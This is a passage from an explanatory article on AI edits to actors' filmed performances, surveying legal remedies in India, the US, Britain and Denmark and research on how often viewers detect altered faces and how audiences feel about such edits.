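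Copyright is no more useful to actors in the United States. Cindy Lee Garcia was paid $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. The film-maker dubbed an insult to the Prophet Muhammad over her voice, though her lips still formed the original line, and used the shot in *Innocence of Muslims* (2012). She received death threats. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that she had no copyright in her performance, so she couldn't use copyright law to make YouTube remove the film. Current software could have changed her lip movements too, but that wouldn't have strengthened her copyright claim.

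### A right that survives the sale

Moral rights are more promising for Dhanush, because they stay with the performer after the producer has bought the other rights. Under section 38B of India's Copyright Act, a performer can stop, or claim damages for, any distortion or other modification of their performance that would harm their reputation. The section has been in force since 2012, the year before *Raanjhanaa* came out. It exempts cuts made in editing and changes needed for purely technical reasons, but making Dhanush's dead character open his eyes fits neither exemption. The protection against distortion even covers extras whose names don't appear in the credits.

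Eros's ownership of the film is therefore not enough to defeat such a claim. Dhanush would still have to show harm to his reputation, which is harder than showing that the new ending is bad. In his statement, he complains mostly about damage to the film. He would need to convince a court that viewers will think he acted or approved the happy ending and will respect him less for it. Eros would point to its label and to the delighted fans. The claim looks arguable, but he could easily lose.

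The woman who smiles slightly at the news of her partner's arrest would find it even harder to win a moral rights claim. The smile turns an innocent character into a guilty one, but audiences don't usually think less of an actress for playing a criminal. She would have a better case if a clumsy edit made her look like a poor actress, so moral rights protect actors better against bad edits than against convincing ones that change the meaning of a scene.

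They might also help with an edit that cinematographer Siddharth Vasani describes to Jain, in which a producer uses AI to make a sensual scene that the actor had refused to play. An actor known for turning down such scenes could show fairly easily how the edit damaged their reputation.

The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, in force since 2020, requires its member countries to give film actors a similar right to object to modifications that harm their reputation. The countries that negotiated the treaty added a statement that narrows this right considerably. Ordinary editing and dubbing don't count as modifications if the actor authorized the use, and using new technology doesn't in itself count as one. The harm to the actor's reputation must also be objective and substantial.

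A producer would probably argue that visual dubbing is a form of dubbing. The treaty's wording on new technology supports that argument, although the negotiators finished it in 2012 and can hardly have had computer-generated lips in mind. An actor would also find it difficult to show substantial harm if the new lines were an accurate translation.

### Rights in a face

Many Indian actors have recently gone to court over AI-made images of themselves and won quickly. They rely on personality rights, which let people control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. In January 2026 Akira Nandan, a 21-year-old student from a famous family of Telugu actors, obtained an order against a studio that had put an hour-long AI film on YouTube with him as the romantic lead. The Telugu version had more than 1.1 million views, according to the Delhi High Court's *Mr Akira Desai alias Akira Nandan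 versus Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* (2026).

The judge relied on a 2010 case about dolls modeled on a singer. Under that case, a claim requires that the public can identify the person and that someone has used their identity for commercial gain without permission. The court in that case also warned that overprotecting celebrities could stifle parody and other free speech. Nandan's lawyer admitted that the law was still at an early stage. The order was temporary, and the judge issued it without hearing the studio's side.

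Bollywood Hungama's *Shruti Haasan gets interim relief from Bombay High Court over AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) reports that Haasan won a similar order in September 2026. Such orders show that judges will act fast against strangers who use an actor's face. Dhanush, by contrast, agreed to appear in *Raanjhanaa* and had a contract with Eros. He would have to persuade a court that his permission covered the ending in which Kundan dies but not the altered one in which he survives.

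American actors also can't always rely on state laws that protect a person's likeness, because federal copyright law can override them when the likeness is part of a film. In *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), two actors sued to stop a company from using their performances in a film for which they said they hadn't received full pay. A California appeals court ruled that they were really trying to control the copying and distribution of a copyrighted film, which only the copyright owner can do.

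The actress with the added smile could argue that her case differs from Fleet's, because he and his colleague objected to the release of what they had performed, while she objects to a smile she never gave. The difference is real, but the producer would answer that the copyright owner also has the right to change the film.

### *Together*: an edit the owner opposed

Copyright helped the actors in *Together* after the film's Chinese version replaced one man's face with a woman's. Viewers at previews in September 2025 posted pictures of the altered wedding scene beside the original. Neon, the American company that held the rights to the film, confirmed that the Chinese distributor, Hishow, had edited it without authorization and demanded that Hishow stop showing the altered version. The planned general release did not go ahead.

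It is therefore well established that the face was changed, but less certain how. Neither company explained how the new face was made, and reports that AI was used are based mainly on how the pictures look. An effects artist could also have replaced the face by hand.

The actor could have argued that the edit violated the Beijing Treaty, which China has joined, and China's civil code, which forbids using information technology to forge somebody's likeness. But he would have had to sue in China over a change that was probably meant to satisfy the censors, and a court there might not have been sympathetic. Neon could act much faster because Hishow needed its permission to show the film. If Neon had approved the edit, as Eros approved its own, the actor would have had only the slower and less certain option of suing.

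### What the contract allows

Actors can avoid some of these problems by negotiating before they sign. In India, producers usually demand the right to exploit a film in any "future mode", including ones nobody has invented yet. One actor told Jain these contracts read like "horror scripts". Ashwth Nair, a lawyer, says he has advised clients to refuse any use of AI in their work. This advice is sensible for a star but less useful to a supporting actor like the one who told Jain he had earned only 70,000 rupees for a film that made a fortune.

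A blanket clause may cover less than producers expect. Under a 2012 amendment to India's Copyright Act, a sale of rights, including performers' rights, doesn't cover a medium or mode of exploitation that wasn't in commercial use at the time of the sale, unless the contract specifically mentions it. An actor could argue that "any future mode" is too general to meet that requirement. That argument may not help with *Ambikapathy*, because Eros showed it in cinemas, which were already in commercial use in 2013. The AI was new, but a court might regard it as a way of making the film rather than exploiting it.

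California has tried to deal with vague clauses directly. Its law AB 2602, in force since January 2025, cancels a contract clause about a digital replica if three things are all true:

- The clause lets a replica do work that the actor would otherwise have done in person.
- It doesn't describe the intended uses in a reasonably specific way.
- The actor had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union agreement that covers them.

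A vague clause can remain valid if the actor had a good lawyer. The law covers new performances by replicas since the start of 2025, even if the actor signed the contract decades ago.

Suppose the actress with the added smile had no lawyer and signed a clause permitting "any digital changes". California's definition of a replica includes a real performance if someone has materially altered its "fundamental character". She could argue that a smile revealing her character's guilt alters the performance that much, although it lasts only half a second, and that it replaced work because the director would otherwise have needed her for a reshoot.

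Even if she won on both points, the court would only cancel the clause. AB 2602 doesn't forbid the edit or set any damages for it. The actress would still need another law that required the producer to get her permission, so she would again have to rely on state likeness rights and face the problem of *Fleet v. CBS*. AB 2602 is most useful before an edit, when a producer's lawyer realizes that the clause may be unenforceable and decides to ask for her permission.

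### The NO FAKES bill

The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a property right in digital replicas of their voice and face. The bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, and sent an amended text to the full Senate six days later. Neither chamber had passed it by then. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

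The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* could cover alterations of real footage, because it uses nearly the same definition of a replica as California, including a real performance whose "fundamental character" somebody has "materially altered". Replacing a swear word with "freaking" would almost certainly not count. Making Kundan survive probably would, since the actor played his death. The guilty smile falls in between. The version introduced in May also exempted uses that are "fleeting or negligible", and a producer would surely argue that this covers the smile, which lasts 12 frames.

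Remixing and "digital remastering" authorized by the copyright holder don't count as making a replica. Remastering usually means improving the picture and sound of an old film. A producer might argue that the word also covers making faces younger or changing lip movements, but it is hard to see how it could cover a new ending.

If the bill became law, an owner like Eros couldn't defend itself by saying it had labeled the new version, because the text explicitly rules that out. The actor could ask a court to stop the release and could claim either $25,000 per film or the actual damages plus the profits from the unauthorized use, whichever was higher. The $25,000 alone wouldn't deter a large studio. For a film with 40 altered shots, it comes to $625 a shot, less than a fifth of Flawless's price for worldwide cinema release. The profits could be far larger, but the actor would have to show how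 much of the film's income came from the altered scenes.

The biggest gap is that producers are not liable for edits covered by a contract that predates the law's enactment. An actor whose 2015 contract allowed all digital changes would gain nothing from the law, even if the producer made the edit in 2030. This exemption protects studios' existing catalogs, where Eros is looking for more films to alter.

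The US Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would set stricter conditions for new contracts. A living person's permission would have to be signed, include a reasonably specific description of the uses, and last no more than ten years. These conditions wouldn't apply where a union contract already deals with replicas. After ten years, the actor would regain control over new replicas, but the producer could keep showing a film that already contained an authorized one.

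The bill would override state laws on replicas in films, except those that existed on January 2, 2025. AB 2602 took effect on January 1, 2025, so it would remain in force.

### Britain and Denmark

British law gives people no general right to control how their face is used. Celebrities can sue a company that falsely suggests they endorse its products, as Rihanna successfully did over a T-shirt with her picture, but that helps little when an actor really did appear in the film. British performers also have a moral right to object to damaging changes to their performances, but it covers live broadcasts and sound recordings, such as audiobooks, and not films. The government has consulted on joining the Beijing Treaty, which would require it to extend the right to films.

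Data protection law also lets British actors ask a company what personal data it holds about them, which could include a 3D model of their face. This may be the only way for an actor to learn that such a model exists. Asking won't necessarily stop anybody from using the model, because film-makers can claim an exemption for artistic work.

With little law to rely on, the actors' union Equity has tried collective pressure. In December 2025 it asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win better AI terms from producers. More than 99% said yes, on a turnout of 75%. The vote only tested opinion, so members who refused a scan because of it would not have had the legal protection of an official strike, which requires a formal ballot.

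Refusing scans would seriously threaten a production that plans to build digital doubles. It would do much less to prevent edits with tools such as DeepEditor and FRAN, which don't need a scan. To keep producers from altering performances, Equity needs terms that govern how they use the footage.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding protection against deepfakes to the country's copyright law. Under the draft, nobody could publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's face, voice or other physical features without consent. The protection would have exceptions for satire and parody, and would last until 50 years after the person's death. A separate rule would protect performers against digital imitations of their performances. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026.

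The draft is better suited to fake videos than to altered films. The change to the wedding scene in *Together* removed a man's face and didn't imitate it. A producer could argue that the added smile doesn't imitate the actress either, because most of what viewers see is the actress herself. She could answer that the smile imitates her acting, and the draft's rule for performers gives her some support. But her claim would still depend on whether she had consented, and a producer would look for that consent in her contract.

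An older rule may help Danish actors more. It gives performers the moral right to object to damaging changes, which they can waive only for uses of a limited kind and extent. A clause allowing every possible alteration forever would probably exceed that limit. Indian and British actors can't count on a similar limit.

### Peter Cushing in *Rogue One*

For the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One* (2016), effects artists changed the face of a living actor, Guy Henry, to look like that of Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994. Cushing had played the same character, Grand Moff Tarkin, in 1977. His executors had given permission, but Tyburn, a small British company that had hoped to recreate him on screen first, sued.

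The Court of Appeal's *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited & Anor v Tyburn Film Productions Limited* (2025) describes an agreement between Cushing and Tyburn. In 1993, when he was terminally ill, Tyburn hired him for a television film that it never made. He agreed that, if he couldn't finish the film, the company could complete his performance with doubles, old footage, computer-generated imagery or any technique invented later. He also promised that, if the film was never made, he would not let anyone else recreate him by these methods without Tyburn's consent, and he agreed to bind his executors to this promise.

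When Tyburn heard about *Rogue One*, it said it had spent about £250,000 on its own project and had lost the chance to be "first out of the gate". It sued the executors for breaking Cushing's promise, and they settled. It also claimed that Lucasfilm and the production company, Lunak, had unjustly enriched themselves at its expense.

Two lower courts thought that this claim should go to trial because the law was unsettled. The Court of Appeal disagreed in December 2025 and threw it out. To win, Tyburn had to show that something of value had passed from it to the film-makers, and the judges found that nothing had. Cushing's performance and image rights belonged to his estate, and Tyburn had only a promise from Cushing. If the executors broke that promise, Tyburn could sue them. It might also have sued Lucasfilm for persuading them to break it, but it hadn't brought that claim. On May 6, 2026,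 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal (*Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd and another v Tyburn Film Productions Limited*, 2026).

The courts never considered whether a studio may recreate a dead actor without permission, because Cushing's estate had agreed. The judgment mentions his "image rights", but nobody had asked the judges to decide what those rights cover or whether Lucasfilm would have needed permission without them. British law on recreating a dead actor against the family's wishes remains unclear.

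California has a stricter law, AB 1836, which took effect in 2025. Anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film without the estate's consent owes at least $10,000. The protection lasts for 70 years after death. The proposed amendment to the NO FAKES bill has the same upper limit, but the estate would have to register and show that the performer's face was still in public use. Having an old film on sale would be enough. If the amendment became law, an estate like Cushing's could control replicas in the United States until 2064.

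The case also matters to living actors who rely on a personal veto. Keanu Reeves's clause binds the producer that signed it. If that producer sells the film, the new owner hasn't promised Reeves anything, and Reeves might have a claim only against the original producer, which may no longer exist. An actor who negotiates such a clause should also get the producer to promise to sell the film only to a buyer who accepts the same terms.

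## How often do viewers notice an altered face?

An actor can object to an edit only after learning about it, and sometimes the audience spots it first, as preview audiences did with the Chinese version of *Together*. Researchers have measured how well people spot such edits, mostly with short clips of somebody talking. When Fried and colleagues tested their text-based editing method, viewers rated 59.6% of the edited clips as real. Part of their doubt about the other 40.4% had nothing to do with the editing, since they also didn't rate 18.6% of the unedited clips as real.

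### Why one percentage misleads

A useful test of whether viewers notice altered faces measures two rates. The hit rate is the share of altered clips that viewers call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untouched clips that they call altered. A viewer who calls every clip altered has a hit rate of 100% but hasn't detected anything, because their false-alarm rate is also 100%.

Fried and colleagues filmed two people saying six sentences each, and then the same sentences with one or more words changed. They used their software to turn the first version of each sentence into the second, producing 12 edited clips to compare with the 24 untouched ones. The 138 participants watched clips one at a time and rated how strongly they agreed that each clip looked real.

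| Does the clip look real? | Edited clips | Untouched clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 30.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 29.0% | 36.6% |
| 3 (undecided) | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 8.7% |
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 7.0% | 0.9% |

If scores of 1 and 2 count as calling a clip altered, the hit rate is 30.4% and the false-alarm rate 9.6%.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". They assume that every clip gives the viewer some feeling that something is wrong, and that altered clips give a stronger feeling on average. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread:

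d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. z(30.4%) is −0.51 and z(9.6%) is −1.31, so d′ is −0.51 − (−1.31) = 0.8. At a d′ of 0, viewers can't tell altered clips from untouched ones. If half the clips are altered, an unbiased viewer with a d′ of 0.8 judges about 66% of them all correctly, and one with a d′ of 2 judges 84% correctly.

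If the undecided answers also count as "altered", the hit rate rises by ten percentage points to 40.4%, and the false-alarm rate rises to 18.6%. The higher hit rate comes only from the change in scoring, and d′ is slightly lower, at 0.65.

Overall accuracy is even less informative, because it depends on the mix of clips. If each clip got the same number of answers, the viewers were right about 70% of the time. Two-thirds of the clips were real, so somebody who called every clip real would have been right 67% of the time.

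In a small test by Sun and colleagues, 11 people judged whether edited expressions were positive or negative. The software had changed only the shape of the face, not the skin. The participants were right 74% of the time, but answering "negative" every time would have scored 71%, because five of the seven emotions were negative.

### When viewers can compare two versions

Viewers spot an edit most easily when they can see the original beside it. The bell-curve model predicts that a viewer with a d′ of 0.8 would pick the altered clip from such a pair about 71% of the time, but would judge single clips correctly about 66% of the time.

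Developers of editing software have mostly used comparisons to show that their method beats older ones. The test of Disney's re-ageing network, for example, compared it only with other systems. Sun and colleagues had 20 people rate the results of several emotion-editing methods but included no unedited clips. Both tests can show which method people prefer, but not how often viewers notice an altered face.

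In one comparison, Sun and colleagues showed eight viewers 14 pairs of edited clips, with and without a step that smooths the face from frame to frame. The viewers preferred the smoothed clip for steadiness in 60% of cases and the unsmoothed one in 14%. They saw no difference in sharpness in 70% of cases. An unsteady face may therefore be easier to notice than a slightly soft one, though eight people are too few to confirm this.

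Cinema audiences can rarely compare versions of a film. They could with *Together*, because the original was already in circulation. Viewers who knew only the Chinese version would have had to spot a flaw in the woman's face to notice the alteration.

### When viewers judge one clip at a time

Fried and colleagues told participants that the study was about video editing, so they were already alert to signs of it. Viewers in other tests have been considerably better at spotting alterations. In the test described earlier, which altered film actors' emotions, viewers gave low realism ratings to about 53% of the altered clips and 3% of the untouched ones (d′ = 1.9). But the altered faces were blurry, which an effects artist would fix before a film was finished.

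In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) tested 501 people on speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Half the speeches were fakes, with altered lips and new words. The researchers told participants that half were fake and gave them the right answer after each speech. When the speeches had both picture and sound, participants caught 87% of the fakes and wrongly suspected 15% of the real speeches, a d′ of about 2.2.

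The researchers then improved the fakes and tested a new group of viewers, who weren't told which speeches were fake or what proportion were. Viewers caught 83% of the fakes voiced by an actor and 72% of those in which software imitated the president's voice. They also wrongly suspected 14% of the real speeches.

Much of this success came from the sound. In the first experiment, accuracy was 86% for video with sound but only 64% for silent video. Viewers of films like *Fall* can't rely on this clue, because the actors recorded the new lines themselves and only the lips were artificial.

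A convincing picture can also make a false voice more believable. Groh and colleagues played real speeches in either the president's own voice or a voice actor's. With audio alone, people recognized the voice actor about 85% of the time. When they also saw genuine video of the president, with lips that matched the words, they recognized the voice actor 75% of the time. A studio that gives a star a dubbing artist's voice could benefit from the same effect if the altered lips look as good as real ones.

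### People compared with machines

In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (March 2026), Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian compared 200 people with 95 detection programs. The programs came from 32 designs, nearly all of which the researchers trained on three different collections of video.

The researchers used two sets of 1,000 videos, each half real and half fake. One set came from YouTube and mostly showed well-lit faces from the front. Its fakes were a mix of face swaps and facial reenactment. For the other set, 100 volunteers filmed themselves at home on their own devices while drinking from a mug or walking around a room. The researchers then swapped their faces using free software. A hundred people judged each set. Each person saw 60 videos of about 30 seconds and rated them on a five-point scale from "definitely a deepfake" to "definitely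 authentic".

| Average accuracy | YouTube videos | Home videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One program | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People's ratings combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Programs' ratings combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and programs combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Accuracy is easier to interpret here because half the videos were fake, so guessing would score 50%. If people mistook real videos for fake as often as fake videos for real, their d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) was about 1.3 for the YouTube videos and 1.6 for the home videos. The programs did little better than guessing on the home videos, which looked different from their training material.

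Combining the judgments of about six people per video raised accuracy by more than 14 points. The combined ratings gave more weight to people who had done well on other videos.

People and programs also made different mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues looked at the videos on which each group's combined ratings were confidently wrong, and found no overlap between the two groups. People had 27 such errors, 22 of which were fakes rated as real. The programs had eight, all real videos rated as fake.

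These results suggest that a deepfake detector would be an unreliable way for an actor to check a film for unauthorized edits. Effects artists and colorists work on many shots that contain no altered faces, and a detector trained on YouTube clips could easily mistake their work for a deepfake. The project began after a judge asked for a fake video of himself chopping wood and detectors failed on it. The researchers suspected that the causes were the moving camera, the zooms and a face that was often small or partly hidden, all of which are common in films.

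People's accuracy on the YouTube videos also rose with the size of the face, from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest. The effect was not clear for the home videos. Blur, head angle and objects in front of the face made no reliable difference to people's accuracy in either set.

Postiglione and colleagues also report that exaggerated expressions made people slightly less accurate on the home videos. But their software found almost no exaggerated expressions in these videos, so the result is too unreliable to show that strong acting, such as in a crying scene, hides an edit.

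### When viewers get a warning

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, ran an experiment with 1,093 people in the UK using a deepfake of Tom Cruise by the effects artist Chris Ume, which is closer to professional film work than most test clips. Participants first watched a minute of a real interview with Cruise, to get used to his face and voice, and then five short videos.

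One group learned beforehand that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only the fourth video was a deepfake, and 21.6% of the group afterwards picked that one and no other.

This figure counts only participants who judged all five videos correctly, since they could pick as many as they liked. Somebody who judges each video correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right in 0.74⁵ = 22% of cases. The result therefore fits well with the 74.3% accuracy that Postiglione and colleagues found on YouTube videos. It is often taken to mean that people are hardly better than chance, because a random choice of one video would be right 20% of the time, but 45% of participants picked more than one. Among those who picked exactly one, 39.3% were right, about twice the chance rate.

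The 45% who picked several videos must each have wrongly picked at least one genuine clip. Groh and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed some people an obvious fake, a man whose face and glasses change shape, before the speeches. Compared with people who hadn't seen it, they said they suspected 7.4 percentage points more of the fakes and 6.3 points more of the real speeches. Seeing the obvious fake mostly made them more suspicious, not much better at telling fake speeches from real ones.

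Knowing about deepfakes had the same limited effect in the UK experiment. In the groups that got no warning, people who had already heard of deepfakes were more likely to report something odd, whether or not a deepfake was present. Participants in the study by Postiglione and colleagues rated their own ability in advance, but their ratings were unrelated to how well they did. They were, however, more confident on average about the particular videos they judged correctly.

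### When nobody mentions fakes

Film audiences usually get no warning that a face has been altered. Lewis and colleagues also gave no warning to their other two groups, and asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of the people who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen five real videos. Both groups most often named the second video, which was real.

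A single experiment of this size can't rule out a small effect, such as the deepfake raising the true figure by about five points. The experiment also tested only one deepfake, which was unusually good.

Groh and colleagues got a different result when they asked 200 people to write down whatever came to mind after each speech. They judged that the comments expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos and about 6% of the real ones. Without sound, the share for fake videos fell to roughly 18%.

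Viewers had caught these same fakes with imitated voices 72% of the time when asked directly. Because the clips didn't change, comparing the two experiments is the best available way to measure the effect of asking. When viewers weren't asked directly, the hit rate fell by more than half and d′ fell from 1.7 to 1.1. Some may have had doubts and not written them down, so the real fall in noticing could be smaller.

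| Test | What viewers knew | Altered clips suspected | Untouched clips suspected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groh and colleagues, first experiment | Half were fake, with answers given | 87% | 15% | 2.2 |
| Groh and colleagues, imitated voices | Asked if each speech was fake | 72% | 14% | 1.7 |
| Fried and colleagues | Asked if each clip looked real | 30% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Groh and colleagues, free comments | Nothing about fakes | 32% | 6% | 1.1 |
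| Lewis and colleagues, no warning | Nothing about fakes | 33% (whole set) | 34% (whole set) | 0 |

The other differences in the table are partly due to the clips. Fried and colleagues changed a few words in an ordinary sentence, while the fake videos showed Trump or Biden giving whole invented speeches, so viewers could also consider whether the president would say such a thing. Viewers can't compare a film character's lines with a real person's record, so the small edits by Fried and colleagues are a better guide to *Fall*.

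### Missing a change of actor

Viewers can miss changes much larger than an altered mouth. *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, a 1997 paper by the psychologists Levin and Simons, describes short films in which one actor replaces another at a cut. In one, a man walks through an empty classroom and starts to sit down. The film cuts to a closer view, and a different man in different clothes finishes sitting down. Only a third of the 40 viewers reported the change, although the actor was the only person on screen.

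Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible change "change blindness". Normally, a sudden change catches the eye because something moves or flickers. A cut changes the whole picture at once, so that movement or flicker is lost among all the others. Viewers then rely on what they remember, which may be little more than "a man is sitting down".

If two-thirds of viewers can miss a new person, most will probably miss a small mismatch between shots, such as an actor's chin being slightly narrower in an altered close-up than in the untouched wide shot before it.

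Viewers' tendency to miss changes across a cut gives the editor much less protection within a shot. Teeth that flicker or lips that close too late create movement that attracts attention, and there is no cut to hide it. A replaced word also differs from a replaced actor because the viewer never saw the original. To notice the replacement, the viewer has to judge that the mouth looks wrong, and people who are bad at remembering a face across a cut may still be good at that.

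Emotional edits are different because the film-maker wants the audience to see the result. Viewers notice changes more easily when they matter to the meaning of a scene, and the tear on Jennifer Connelly's cheek would have been pointless if nobody had seen it. But viewers don't know that an artist put it there, so an edit can go undetected even when the tear or smile it produces is easy to see.

An edit that viewers don't notice can also leave a trace in their memory. *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects* describes three experiments with motion pictures in which people who had missed a change later recognized the changed object at better than chance levels in almost all conditions. People who had noticed the change recognized the object no better. A half-second smile may therefore affect viewers even if nobody in a test audience mentions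 it.

### From short clips to a whole film

No published experiment appears to have tested how often audiences notice altered performances in a feature film. A production could run one at its test screenings. It would film an actor saying a line with the swear word and again with the milder word, then use software to turn the first take into the second. Half the audience would see the altered take and half the real take of the milder word. Everyone would then answer a questionnaire about the whole film that didn't mention lips. Fried and colleagues used essentially this design, but here viewers would see the line as part of a story and get no hint of what to look for.

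Until somebody does this, the clip experiments are the best guide. Film edits are probably harder to notice than the test clips, because an artist has checked the shot, the audience is following a plot, and the altered part may last less than a second. Most of the test clips were also made with older software. The reenactment clips in the March 2026 comparison included some made with Wav2Lip, a system from 2020.

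The typical face in the YouTube set took up only about 5% of the frame, while a face in a cinema close-up can fill most of it. If accuracy keeps rising with the size of the face, the tests underestimate how easily audiences spot a bad close-up. But nobody has tested faces that large on a cinema screen, and a sharper picture would also show viewers more of what the software got right.

In the UK experiment, people who knew Tom Cruise well were no better than others at finding the fake. They rated their own familiarity, however, and "very familiar" can mean having seen three of his films or thirty. Whether viewers can spot the alteration matters a little less with de-ageing, because anyone who knows that Robert De Niro was 76 when *The Irishman* came out knows that his young face is artificial, however good it looks.

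The effect of repeat viewing is harder to judge. Groh and colleagues found that practice helped only slightly, but their participants were watching new clips. When people learned the right answer after each speech, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per speech, or about four points over the whole session. Without answers, accuracy didn't clearly rise in two experiments, but it rose by 0.3 points per clip in the experiment with the voice actors. A viewer at home can play the same two seconds many times, or slow them down as Rob Hall of Flawless does to check his own work.

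Audience size matters more than individual skill in whether an edit gets noticed. *Fall* sold nearly 790,000 tickets, according to the database cited earlier. If one viewer in 10,000 noticed a particular edit, that would be about 79 people, and any of them could post the shot online. Others would then know where to look for the supposed problem. In the March 2026 study, combined ratings were much more accurate than one person's alone, although the participants judged separately and so couldn't mislead each other.

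Online suspicion can easily be wrong, because nearly all the shots in a film have unaltered faces. Lewis and colleagues set out the calculation:

chance that a suspected shot is altered = (hit rate × share altered) ÷ (hit rate × share altered + false-alarm rate × share untouched)

In a hypothetical film of 1,500 shots, 30 of them altered, a viewer with the rates from Fried and colleagues' test would suspect about 9 of the altered shots and about 141 of the 1,470 untouched ones. Only 6% of the suspected shots would be altered. A viewer who isn't looking for edits would wrongly suspect fewer shots, but complaints like those about the mouths in *The Christmas Switch* are still weak evidence that anybody altered the footage.

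For finished films, there are only anecdotes. Grace Caroline Currey, for example, said she couldn't tell which of her scenes in *Fall* had changed, according to PetaPixel. She should be a good judge, since she knows her own face and was there when the scenes were shot. She probably meant that the altered lines looked natural, since she could presumably have identified some of them from the words alone if she remembered swearing. But she was talking about her own film around the time of its release, and nobody tested her on a mixture of altered and untouched lines.

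Andrew Liszewski, a reporter at Gizmodo, had the opposite impression of clips made with the same software. Papercup's *How AI advances became an ethical issue* quotes him as writing that they "don't look as natural as the original performances do". Papercup sells artificial voices for dubbing, so it had a reason to quote a critic of altered lips. Liszewski also knew that the software had altered the clips and was comparing them with the originals, which makes faults easier to find. Most people who saw *Fall* in a cinema didn't know it had been altered and had no original to compare it with.

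## Do viewers object once they know, and must they be told?

People can notice an altered face without objecting to it, as when audiences enjoy *The Irishman* knowing that Robert De Niro's young face is artificial. They may also object to a change they never noticed. Somebody who cried with Jennifer Connelly in *Blood Diamond* may feel cheated when they read, years later, that an effects artist added her tear. Detection experiments can't predict this reaction, because it depends on what viewers learn about a scene, not on what they see in it.

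### An experiment with invented remakes

In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) studied how people react to films with swapped faces. They told participants that the study was about recent remakes. Each person read short descriptions of six remakes, four real and two invented, and watched clips for three of them. The invented remakes came from a set of four: Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie in *The Shining*, Will Smith in *The Matrix*, Chris Pratt in *Indiana Jones* and Charlize Theron in *Captain Marvel*. The clips for these were deepfakes made by internet users. After excluding people who hadn't watched the clips or had looked up the answers, the researchers had 436 participants, with an average age of 25.

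On average, 49% of participants falsely remembered an invented remake. Those who saw a deepfake were no more likely to do so than those who only read the description.

| Invented remake | False memories after a deepfake | False memories after text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |

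None of these differences was statistically significant. The 49% is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted anyone who said they had at least heard of the remake. The high figure for *Captain Marvel* may also reflect confusion with the real 2019 film of that name. When participants then learned that some of the films might be invented, they rated the invented ones at about 30 and the real ones at 66 on a scale from 0 (definitely not real) to 100 (definitely real).

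The researchers then explained how deepfakes work and asked whether participants wanted the ability to recast films to suit their taste. About 31% said yes, 55% said no and 15% were unsure. Among the 263 participants who gave reasons, those in favor liked the idea of removing an actor they disapproved of or seeing a favorite in a new role, and one mentioned replacing actors' lips instead of dubbing.

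The objections were more varied. Participants worried that actors would lose credit, pay or the choice of which films to appear in, and many thought a swapped face would spoil the acting. Others felt viewers should respect the director's casting. Some said friends couldn't discuss a film if each had seen a different version, or complained of already having too much choice. One wrote that "art should not be customisable to the viewer". A smaller number raised concerns about propaganda, pornography and copyright.

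We can't infer from the 55% how many people would object to the edits in *Fall*, because the study didn't test small changes to an actor's own performance. Some of the reasons for objecting still apply, since an actress whose tears come from an effects artist may also lose credit and choice. But everyone in the cinema sees the same tears, so the audience can still discuss the film, and respect for the director would favor the edit if the director asked for it. Murphy and colleagues also note that they had just tried to plant false memories in the participants, which may have made their answers more negative.

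### What film audiences say they accept

In October 2025, YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 American adults which uses of AI in film were acceptable. The answers below cover the uses closest to altering a performance, plus two more drastic ones for comparison.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Dubbed soundtracks | 52% | 27% | 20% |
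| Spoken dialogue in a language the actors don't know | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| De-ageing an actor | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| An AI character in a human actor's role | 18% | 65% | 17% |

Survey respondents were evenly divided on de-ageing, with a margin of error of four points. Acceptance was lowest where AI took over most of the actor's job. People might therefore accept a changed word about as readily as a dubbed soundtrack, but this is a guess, because the survey had no questions about altered lips or expressions. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* also reports the greatest discomfort with replacing actors with digital replicas or synthetic performers, while about a third of respondents were indifferent.

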